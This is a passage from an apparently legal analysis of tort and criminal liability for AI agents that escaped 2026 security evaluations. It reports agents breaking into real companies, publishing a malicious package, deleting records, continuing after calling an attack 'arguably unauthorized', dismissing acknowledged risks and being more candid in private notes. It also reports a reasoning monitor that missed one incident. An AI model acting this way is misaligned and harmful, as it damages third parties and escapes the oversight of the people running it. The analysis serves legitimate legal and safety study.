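However, a court could not use this value of P, because Anthropic counted the three incidents in July, after they had happened. The court would have to judge Anthropic on what a careful laboratory would have expected when it set up the tests. Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, believed that the practice machines had no internet connection. If they were right, the chance of a break-in was close to zero, so the risk depended on how likely they were to be wrong. Suppose a careful planner would have expected three break-ins if the machines did have a connection. The expected loss would then be $150,000 if the chance of a connection was 5% and $300,000 if it was 10%, so a $200,000 check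 would be worth making only if that chance was above one in fifteen.

Hindsight can also make L look too small. Only 15 systems installed the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, because PyPI removed it after about an hour. Anyone assessing the risk beforehand would have had to consider that it might stay up for a week.

The most basic check, logging in to a practice machine and trying to open an outside website, takes a minute and costs far less than $200,000. Anthropic has named other precautions that could have helped: watching the logs as the tests ran, reading more of the transcripts, and telling the model which systems were in scope. Adding a sentence about scope costs almost nothing, but watching every run is expensive, and a laboratory that had confirmed its machines were offline might reasonably do less of it. Whether a precaution is worth its cost depends on how much harm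 it would prevent that the others would not.

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June. By 5 July the company knew that someone or something had taken control of its package server, yet it restarted its security evaluations two days later. The risk had plainly risen, while the burden of waiting was some delay to a testing programme. OpenAI can reply that it revoked credentials and blocked the routes it had found. A court would have to decide whether a careful laboratory would have kept the agents off until it understood how they had got in. A careful laboratory probably would have, so the case for breach is stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic.

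AISI deliberately gave the agents an internet connection, so it cannot argue that one seemed unlikely. The obvious precaution was to list what the agents must not do online, which would have taken very little effort.

### Proving carelessness from the outside

A victim rarely knows what happened inside a laboratory, but Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, argues that the victim does not always need to. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that without examining the car's software. Ramakrishnan would add a similar rule to negligence law. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort for a person, the victim could take the case to a jury with no further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still find that the laboratory had been careful.

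One of his reasons is that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many people who understand these models have worked for the laboratories, may still own shares in them, or belong to testing organisations that need the laboratories' permission to examine new models.

But Ramakrishnan also warns that any form of liability gives developers a reason not to look for harm they may have caused. None of the victims Anthropic contacted about its incidents had noticed anything, so they would probably never have known they had a claim if the company had not searched its records. A rule that makes carelessness easier to prove helps victims who know whom to sue, but it also increases the liability a laboratory risks by searching honestly for harm.

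### When everybody else does the same

A laboratory might answer that it tested models as other laboratories did. Hand dealt with that kind of defence in the Second Circuit's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), 15 years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio. LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper* records that four other tugs on the same route sheltered at the Delaware breakwater the evening before, partly because of radio forecasts.

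Radios were not yet standard equipment on tugs, but a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Casebriefs' *The T. J. Hooper* explains that the court held industry custom did not excuse the owner, because courts decide what prudence requires.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's practice of reading only a sample of its transcripts after the tests, and to AISI's practice of giving agents internet access in all its security testing. If every other laboratory followed either practice, that would be some evidence that it was reasonable, but a court could still call it careless. But custom carries weight when the right precaution is unclear. In *Carroll Towing*, the court left open whether a barge needed an attendant at night, because the custom of the harbour might settle that.

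A victim would also have to identify a precaution that was available at the time. The tug owner lost partly because other tugs were already using radios. In the spring of 2026 a laboratory could easily have checked whether its machines could reach the internet and given its agents a written scope, which human testers had received for years under their professional rules. It is less clear that the laboratory could have bought a monitor able to recognise one real attack among thousands of practice ones.

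### Who could still be surprised after July 2026

In 1947 two patients in an English hospital became paralysed after a spinal anaesthetic. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had apparently seeped in through cracks too fine to see. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) the Court of Appeal found no negligence, because nobody in the profession had known of this danger in 1947. By the time of the trial a textbook had warned of it, and a hospital that repeated the mistake would have been liable.

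The same reasoning might apply to the laboratories, so that only the one with the first break-in could plead surprise. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler takes a cautious version of this view in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. It writes that two disclosures in nine days are not an industry pattern, but that they do mean the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

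However, the break-ins did not happen in the order they were disclosed. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July dates from April, about three months before OpenAI announced anything, and the case that Anthropic found in August dates from January, so Anthropic could not have learned from OpenAI's mistakes when it set up those tests. The failures also differed in kind. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that somebody had left open. A laboratory that reads about the Hugging Face attack has a good reason to inspect its package server, but may not think to check whether a partner's machines are online.

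This reply is only a partial defence, because a defendant can be liable without being able to foresee exactly how an accident would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and that was enough for liability. Since July 2026 any laboratory should foresee that a model which cannot reach its practice target may attack a real company, even if the laboratory cannot foresee how.

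Which precautions are reasonable still depends partly on whether the laboratory knew about the route the model used. A laboratory that tests its connections and fixes the flaws it knows about may have built its test environment carefully enough, even if a model gets out through an unknown flaw. It might still be negligent for failing to monitor what the model did next.

Some writers doubt that foreseeability can work for AI agents. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the "responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias's 2004 term for the problem that neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame either. Lior's answer, discussed by Yao (2026) in *Acting with AI*, is that such failures are foreseeable as a class even when the particular failure is not. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty but thinks it does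 little to divide the fault among several parties.

The laboratories cannot easily plead unpredictability. Anthropic tests models before release "precisely because we don't yet know" what they can do, and someone who knows that a machine is unpredictable has a reason to limit what it can reach. A milder warning came in September 2024, when OpenAI reported that its o1 model had looked for another way in after a capture-the-flag target failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control program and used it to get the flag, though it did not attack any outsider.

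### Would more care have prevented the break-ins?

A careless laboratory is liable only for losses that proper care would have prevented. In Anthropic's incidents, that link is easy to show if the missing precaution was a test of whether the machines were online. If someone had found that they were and disconnected them, the models could not have reached the three companies.

Causation is harder to show if the missing precaution was an instruction about scope. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 stopped acting against the real company's website when the operator's message prohibited access. Mythos 5 often carried on if the reminder came even a few turns too early. A civil court needs to find only that the instruction would more likely than not have worked, so on this evidence a victim of Opus 4.7 would have a stronger case than a victim of Mythos 5.

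A victim would have to say what OpenAI should have done after the warnings. Stopping only the run of 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents that OpenAI started later. Blocking the known routes was not enough either, because the agents were back online by 8 July. The victim's best argument is that OpenAI should have kept its agents off until it had traced how they got out and how they were communicating.

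A stranger's deliberate crime sometimes relieves a careless defendant of liability, though usually not when the crime is just what the defendant should have guarded against, as with the boys and the yacht. A laboratory might similarly argue that the agent's own decision was the real cause of the harm. California restricts this argument further. Under AB 316, a 2025 statute, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead the system's autonomy as a defence in itself, as Yao explains. The defendant can still dispute foreseeability and causation, and can argue that others were at fault.

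### When an agent only copies data

The last element is damage, which several victims would have trouble establishing. Agents copied credentials and private code from Hugging Face, whose staff then had to investigate the intrusion and shut the attackers out. This work cost money, but the servers still worked and Hugging Face still had its code. Under the traditional rule, this looks like purely economic loss.

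Ramakrishnan gives a similar example. A model keeps entering a company's database without deleting or damaging anything, and the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. He concludes that tort law currently offers the company nothing, and cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). In that case, a former Intel employee had sent thousands of critical emails to Intel staff. California's highest court held that this was not a trespass to Intel's computers, because the emails had neither damaged the computers nor interfered with how they worked.

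The CFAA does let owners recover the cost of responding to an intrusion, but it requires intentional access, and a laboratory that did not know what its agents were doing will deny that it intended any. A company could therefore lose under the CFAA when the laboratory was only careless, and if the agent only copied data, its negligence claim could fail too. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would close this gap.

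Other victims have better claims. Opus 4.7 deleted records, and deleting data is at least closer to the traditional idea of damage than copying it, although American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether lost data counts as damaged property. The owners of the systems that installed Mythos 5's package might be able to show that the malware impaired their machines. In the clinic example, the pharmacy has a stronger case for its deleted record than it would have if the agent had only read it.

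### Dividing the loss

At least two companies are possible defendants over Anthropic's incidents. Irregular built the exercises, chose a company name that matched a real web address and provided machines that were connected to the internet. Anthropic set the task, turned off the filters, told the model that it had no internet access and stated no limits. Neither company knew that the machines were online. Anthropic has written that measures "on both our side and our partner's" could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

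The victims made the attacks easier. According to Anthropic, the models got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. In one case the application displayed its credentials on a debugging page that anyone could open. The security company that installed Mythos 5's package seems to have assumed that packages from PyPI were safe to run. Its scanner existed to find unsafe packages, so a court might expect more care from the company than from an ordinary business.

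If a laboratory is found negligent, most American states reduce what it must pay if the victim was careless too. This rule, called comparative fault, would not help a burglar who entered through an unlocked door. In *Carroll Towing*, the barge's owner recovered everything for the collision, because an attendant could not have prevented it. An attendant could have prevented the sinking, so the owner bore a third of that loss and the two careless companies bore a third each. A company with a weak password might similarly bear part of the loss from the break-in. If it had also kept no backups, it might bear more of the loss from the deleted records.

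Suppose a victim loses $1 million, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the laboratory, 30% to the evaluation partner and 20% to the victim. The victim can recover $800,000. Under joint liability, the victim may collect the full $800,000 from either defendant, which can then claim the other's share from it. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The choice between the two rules matters most when one defendant cannot pay.

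| Who bears the $1 million | Both defendants can pay | Partner is bankrupt, joint liability | Partner is bankrupt, several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $500,000 | $800,000 | $500,000 |
| Evaluation partner | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Victim | $200,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |

States differ on which rule they use. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, keeps joint liability for financial losses. That suits these cases, because the victim had no say in which partner the laboratory hired. The laboratory's contract with its partner may also require one to reimburse the other, but this does not bind the victim.

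The percentages are only an illustration, but there are good reasons to give the laboratory the largest share. It chose to run a model without the usual filters, wrote the false statement in the prompt, and could have tested the connection itself. Lior also thinks that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy a model if their choices contribute to the harm. The partner should still bear a substantial share, since it had built the environment and was well placed to know what was connected to what. A weak password justifies a modest share at most, because it explains how the agent got in but not why it was attacking the company.

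Two other parties contributed less directly to the Hugging Face attack. Somebody had left 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, and a Modal customer had left open the application that the agents used as a base. Both were careless with their own security, but it would be hard to argue that they owed Hugging Face a duty to protect it from OpenAI's agents.

### The careful tester and the careful operator

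Two obvious ways to judge whether somebody took enough care are to compare the agent with a careful human tester and to compare its operator with a careful operator.

The agents do badly on the first comparison. Anthropic itself thinks a human player would probably have realised, at some point between looking for a phone number and uploading malware, that this was no longer an exercise. But an agent owes no legal duty of care, so the fact that it behaved worse than a person would have does not by itself show that anyone was negligent.

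Comparing a model's conduct with a human's can also excuse a careless company. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer has attached a faulty database. The model may have been right to rely on the database, but that should not excuse the developer for supplying it. Anthropic told its models in their prompts that they were offline, which raises the same problem. The more reasonable it was for the models to rely on that statement, the better their conduct compares with a human tester's, and the more Anthropic appears at fault for making it.

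It is also unclear which human the model should be compared with. Once most testers use a model, comparing the model with the typical tester largely means comparing it with itself.

Comparing the operator with a careful operator avoids these difficulties and is how negligence already works. *When AI goes rogue*, a commentary by the UK law firm BTO, emphasises who controlled the tool, how it was safeguarded and whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk. The comparison with a human tester is still useful as evidence. If any competent tester would have asked for a scope, a careful operator should have supplied one. But the standard is vague, and an operator may not find out what counted as careful until a jury decides.

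### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao proposes something more definite. Despite its name, the Reasonable Agent Standard is a test of how a developer designed an agent and not of how the agent behaved. It has four requirements:

- The agent must describe any high-risk action and get a person's confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties or commit the user to significant spending.
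- When it gives advice that someone may rely on, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, the system must check periodically that the agent is still pursuing what the user asked for.
- Whoever controls the logs must keep tamper-evident records of prompts, actions and approvals. If records are missing, a court may hold that against them.

Yao gives an example of what the standard is meant to prevent. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A confirmation step would have stopped this, and a judge can check whether a product has one without understanding how the model works.

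The standard is less helpful for the laboratories' tests. A confirmation step would have caught Mythos 5 before it published its package, but only if the scaffold had classed the upload as affecting third parties, and everyone involved thought the registry was out of reach. Someone would also have had to be available to approve or refuse the upload, in a programme of more than 100,000 runs. The laboratories already had logs, but nobody read them in time. The four requirements also don't cover testing the network connection or responding properly to an alarm, and the most important failures at Anthropic and OpenAI were in these areas. The standard could work well as a minimum for agents that companies sell, but a laboratory could meet most of it and still be negligent.

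Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet compared the standard with court decisions, and that users may get into the habit of approving whatever appears on the screen.

### Would the Gottheimer–Lawler bill settle the standard?

On 9 September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in response to the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The bill would have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the standards would advise organisations on how to keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time and cut off their access at any time.

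NIST would have a year after the bill's enactment to write the standards. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would press companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

Courts often accept a voluntary standard as evidence of what careful organisations do, but the standard does not decide a negligence case. A laboratory that ignored NIST's advice on monitoring would have to explain why. Following the advice would give it a good argument but not a complete defence, because a court can find that common practice was itself careless, as it did when the tug owner relied on the habits of other tug owners.

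The bill is mainly about agents on an organisation's own network. That would cover OpenAI's research network, where real-time monitoring and a quick way to cut off access might have prevented the attack. It would also help defendants, because a laboratory could argue that a victim without an inventory had failed to protect itself. The sponsors' summary contains nothing about keeping an agent under test away from other people's systems, so courts would still have to decide what a careful operator would do there.

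## Intent: whose state of mind counts?

A laboratory can be negligent even if nobody there wanted harm or knew that an agent had left its practice network. US and UK hacking statutes, however, require a particular state of mind. The agents in the 2026 break-ins left extensive written reasoning about whose systems they were attacking, but no published evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted the attacks or knew about them as they happened.

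### Four states of mind

Suppose a tester at a security firm starts an AI agent to test a clinic's booking website, and the agent enters a computer belonging to the pharmacy next door. The tester's criminal liability depends on her state of mind when she started the agent.

She acts intentionally if she wants to get into the pharmacy's computer, perhaps to read a neighbour's prescriptions. Using an agent makes her no less responsible, just as a burglar is no less responsible for sending a small child through the window.

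She acts with knowledge if she has no interest in the pharmacy but is practically certain that the agent will enter its machine. For example, she may recognise the pharmacy's address on the list of targets but start the agent anyway because correcting the list would require another meeting.

She is reckless if she is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway. For example, the agent may have gone outside the list on its last two jobs, but she leaves the gateway that would block this turned off because it slows the work down.

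She is wilfully blind if she strongly suspects that an address belongs to the pharmacy and tells her junior not to look it up, so that nobody can say later that they knew. Courts generally treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning it. The defendant had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. A tester who never wonders who owns the address is careless but not wilfully blind.

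### What the two statutes require

The offences in the CFAA differ in what the offender must intend, as do those in the UK's Computer Misuse Act. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses the CFAA offences in light of the July incidents.

| Offence | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA: obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | None required |
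| CFAA: computer fraud | Knowing access without authorisation | Intent to defraud |
| CFAA: sending harmful code | Knowing transmission of the code | Intent to cause damage |
| CFAA: reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
| CFAA: damage and loss | Intentional access without authorisation | None required |
| UK, section 1: unauthorised access | Intent to get access, knowing that it is unauthorised | None required |
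| UK, section 3: impairing a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Intent or recklessness |

Recklessness appears twice in the table, both times in the column for harm. A tester who is merely reckless about whether her agent will enter the pharmacy's machine has not committed the CFAA's offence of reckless damage, because she did not intend the entry. The result is much the same under section 3 of the UK Act, which requires her to know that the act is unauthorised.

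Under the UK Act, the intention need not concern any particular computer. Someone who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find therefore intends each break-in, even if she never learns who the victims are. The laboratories, by contrast, wanted their agents to break into a practice machine that they had the right to attack.

A victim who sues under the CFAA has to prove a violation of the statute, so the same mental elements apply. The statute also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software. A developer would rely on that rule if a victim claimed that the developer's model was too prone to attacking other people's systems.

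### Robert Morris's worm

The leading case on the CFAA's mental element concerns a worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in November 1988. The worm spread from computer to computer through security holes. Morris did not want it to slow the computers down, so he had it check whether a copy was already running before it installed another. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by making a computer falsely report a copy, so Morris had it install itself one time in seven even when a computer reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same computer. Copies piled up until machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding.

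Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause damage as well as to enter the computers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit held that intent to enter was enough. The statute at the time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and caused a loss by doing so, and the judges read "intentionally" as applying only to the access. They upheld his sentence of three years' probation, community service and a fine. Congress has since rewritten the damage offences, but the one for damage and loss still requires intent only for the access.

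Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* as a guide for AI agents, because the worm spread without further direction from its author. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim that Porsche had intentionally accessed a car through a remote software update, although the damage was unintended.

Both cases help a prosecutor only if the entry was intentional. Morris wrote his worm to get into other people's computers, and Porsche sent its update to customers' cars. OpenAI told its agents to attack practice software. If it had instead told them to enter Hugging Face's servers without changing anything, it could not have defended itself under *Morris* by arguing that it meant no harm.

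The legislative history that the Second Circuit relied on helps the laboratories. In 1986 Congress changed the state of mind required for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to protect people who access someone else's files by mistake.

### What federal prosecutors must be ready to prove

Under the US Justice Department's charging policy, prosecutors must be able to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, citing the department's website). The defendant need not have known the law, but must have known, for example, that the machine belonged to someone who had not agreed to the test.

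Anthropic's staff thought the practice machines were offline, so they did not know about any access to a real company. AISI's staff knew that their agents were online, because they had connected them, but this does not mean they knew that an agent would act against a particular person's account.

Since 2022 the department has also told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The policy covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harming people and use the results mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. Searching for flaws to extort money from the owners does not qualify. A defendant has no right to enforce the policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or a victim who sues.

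This policy fits the laboratories badly. They were testing how well their own models could attack, and nobody was trying to find or fix flaws at Hugging Face. A laboratory that relied on the policy would also be in the odd position of defending its purpose in making an entry it says it never meant to make. The policy is more useful to a tester who deliberately examines a stranger's website, reports a flaw and takes nothing.

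On 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the Hugging Face attack, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Cohen and colleagues, it directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order explicitly covers using AI agents to take data for a later crime. A president can set prosecutors' priorities but can't change what they have to prove, so Cohen and colleagues overstate the order's legal effect when they warn that companies may now face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. Someone who sends an agent to steal from Hugging Face is a more likely target than those companies, and doing so was already a crime before June.

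Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that Kash Patel, the FBI's director, has since told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create rogue models with "the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific and said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law. The FBI had not announced any investigation of the laboratories by late September.

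### Replace "AI agent" with "employee"

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm made the best-known argument for treating the Hugging Face attack as a crime. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports about OpenAI's agents, they would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Representative Ted Lieu had made the point more briefly in August. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from his office, states that the same acts would be a felony if a human had done them.

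Lieu is probably right that seven hundred employees who broke into a company, collected its passwords and downloaded its private code would have committed acts the CFAA forbids. Johnson agrees that a human who did this would almost certainly face charges.

Ohm's word "confession" is accurate only if the agents' messages also show what the agents knew and intended. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. An employee who wrote that would struggle to persuade a jury that she thought she had permission. Jurors can rely on such a note because people who write down a doubt about what they are doing usually have one, but it is much less certain that a model's written reasoning reveals what determines its actions.

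American law makes it fairly easy to hold a company responsible for an employee's crime. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court allowed the conviction of a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates, because they had acted within the scope of their jobs. In a 1972 case about a hotel's purchasing agent, the Ninth Circuit held that an employee's crime can count against the company even when the company had forbidden it. An OpenAI employee who broke into Hugging Face to finish a test that OpenAI had set might therefore make the company guilty, even if the employee had been told to attack only the practice software.

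English law makes it harder to convict a company. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a branch manager had failed to notice that his shop was charging full price for washing powder advertised at a discount. The House of Lords held that his fault was not Tesco's, because he was not one of the people who directed the company. Since 2023, a senior manager's acts can also make a company guilty of certain economic crimes, and a 2025 government bill set out to extend that rule to all offences. But an ordinary security tester is not a senior manager, so an English court might not convict the employer even if every agent had been a human tester who confessed.

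Ohm's final step substitutes software for the employee, and former Justice Department officials mostly reject it. Kiran Raj, a former senior official there, told Tucker that nothing indicates the companies directed their agents to enter another network. He added that whatever an agent "may intentionally be doing" would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Leonard Bailey, who led the department's cybersecurity unit and helped develop its policy on good-faith research, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute.

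Raj and Bailey have the stronger argument under current law. A company is liable for an employee's crime because the employee has committed one. An AI agent cannot be guilty of a crime under existing law, so there is no crime to attribute to the company unless a human had the necessary intent.

Ohm does not seem to think the substitution would secure a conviction. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), he acknowledges that autonomous systems create difficulties for criminal statutes that depend on human intent. His argument works better as a criticism of those statutes, because they let a company that does the work with software avoid the criminal liability it might have had if its staff had done the same things for the same reasons.

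The comparison is also weaker for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. An employee who believed her employer's assurance that all the companies in front of her were fictional would not know the facts that made her access unauthorised, though it is harder to say how long she could go on believing it.

### Could a model's knowledge count as the company's?

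A prosecutor might try to avoid the problem by attributing the model's apparent knowledge to the person or company using it, without treating the model as a criminal. The law already does this with companies and their human agents. If a buyer's representative learns that a house has a leaking roof, the law will usually treat the buyer as knowing it too. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the American rules, does not extend this to software. It treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

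In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose state of mind counted when software made a contract. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies through a program that its director had written. If the program ran out of market data, it used a fallback price of ten bitcoins for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. After a fault on Quoine's exchange, the exchange's software forcibly closed some other customers' positions and bought ether for them at that price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known that the other side was making a mistake. The majority looked at what the director knew when he wrote the program and found that he had not been trying to profit from such a mistake.

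That approach works when a program does only what its programmer told it to. B2C2's director had typed in the number ten, so a court could ask him why. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face, so a court using the same approach would find that no programmer knew about the attack.

A company may count as knowing less when it replaces people with software. If a bank's clerk notices a suspicious payment, the bank may count as knowing about it, but if a program flags the same payment in a file nobody reads, the bank may not. The answer may depend on whether the program's output reaches a person who is supposed to act on it. OpenAI's security alert of 27 June reached staff, so what they learned from it can count as the company's knowledge, but most of the agents' messages to one another did not reach staff.

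A court could go further and treat an operator as knowing everything in its logs. Under this rule, OpenAI would have "known" everything on the agents' message board, although no human could have read it all in time. An offence meant to require awareness would then require only that the operator had stored the information. If the operator should have read the logs, negligence law already covers its failure to do so.

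### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Even if the law allowed attribution, someone would have to establish what the model knew. The most detailed attempt so far, Anthropic's experiments on the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, shows how difficult this is.

Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, by itself, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified new evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of all actions. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

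The gap suggests that the model could recognise the signs but interpreted them differently during its task. It does not directly measure dishonesty, because Anthropic asked the copies whether each result was real, while the original model was free to ignore the question. The copies also saw the results without the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access.

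Anthropic also paused the saved run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to upload the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% within about 200 actions and was close to zero when the package went online. It rose again after the scaffold condensed, for the second time, the record of the run that the model could see.

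Sometimes the model acknowledged a small chance of harm, such as 10%. When Anthropic then asked why it was continuing, it took this back 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it said there was a 5% chance that its target was real, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when asked in a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

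A person who behaved like this would look reckless and perhaps wilfully blind, because she noticed a danger to strangers, talked herself out of worrying about it when challenged, and was more candid in private. That inference holds only if her actions depended on what she believed. Anthropic tested this assumption by changing the evidence.

In replays, Anthropic edited a tool's output shortly before the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to the upload, to make the internet look more obviously real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the practice environment in about 45%. Evidence that the internet was fake also made little difference to its actions. At an earlier point, when the model was only exploring, it acted outside the practice environment more often, but again the rate did not clearly depend on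 the evidence.

When Anthropic added a line to the tool's output stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. So the model could respond to the difference between real and simulated targets, but only when told explicitly, as strong hints were not enough.

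These results can be interpreted in at least two ways. The model may have had something like a belief that the internet was real and disregarded that belief. Or its statements about reality may have had little influence on its actions. A court that treated the statements as a confession would be assuming the first interpretation.

Anthropic lists many limits to its methods. A model's text does not always reveal what affects its decisions, and its answers change with the wording of a question. An edited replay cannot fully reproduce the original environment, and a model that starts in the middle of an attack may continue just because the attack is already under way. The tools that translate a model's internal activity into words can produce made-up explanations. Anthropic used language models to grade most of the results and could not check every grade by hand. It therefore trusts comparisons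 between conditions more than any single percentage.

One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A human juror who read the same transcript might make the same mistake or the opposite one.

### What the people in the company knew

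Nobody at Anthropic read the transcript during the run, so a prosecutor cannot use the experiments to show a human state of mind. The prosecutor would have to rely on what the staff knew, and that knowledge may be spread across many people.

American courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew and attributed all of it to the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and others knew the rest, the bank knew them all. The appeal court upheld the instruction. Later courts have been more cautious. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to combine employees' innocent knowledge to prove that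 a government contractor had knowingly made a false claim.

Combining what different people at OpenAI knew would help a prosecutor, but it could support a finding of recklessness at most. Between them, they saw the warning signs of May, June and early July, and knew that the company's agents could get out and sometimes did. But none of them knew that agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended, so their combined knowledge is evidence only of a known risk.

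Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer who spoke to Johnson, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it did not know what its model might do. After several incidents, he says, another one is at least "knowing". By late September Meta and Google had also disclosed intrusions by models under test.

Kajunju treats knowing that something can happen as knowing that it will. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If Anthropic repeated the whole programme without fixing anything, and the runs were independent, the chance of another incident would be about 95%.

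| | One run | 141,006 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of incidents | 0.00002 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one incident | 0.002% | about 95% |

The person who starts a single run therefore takes a tiny risk of harming a stranger, while the manager who approves the whole programme can be almost certain that it will harm one. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons calls the manager's kind of near-certainty statistical knowledge. A construction company may know from experience that a very large project will kill somebody, but courts do not usually treat the company as having knowingly killed that person. One reason is that the company may have done everything reasonable to prevent the death. A laboratory that repeated the tests with the same open connection would not have taken reasonable precautions, and a court should find it at least reckless.

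Cohen and colleagues see a plausible recklessness case in a laboratory's decision to disable its safeguards while leaving a route to outside networks. Michael Zweiback, a former head of the cybercrime section in the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. But the CFAA's recklessness offence requires intentional access to the victim's computer, and a reckless decision about a test environment is not intentional access. The offence also requires damage, and Opus 4.7's deletion of records fits that requirement better than the copying of code by OpenAI's agents.

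Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. Such a record can show that the company took the danger seriously, but it can also prove that the company knew about the danger. It therefore helps only if the precautions were good enough to justify going ahead.

A California court may consider some of these questions before a federal prosecutor does. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's computer-access law. That law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to do so. According to Liu, the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages.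 OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

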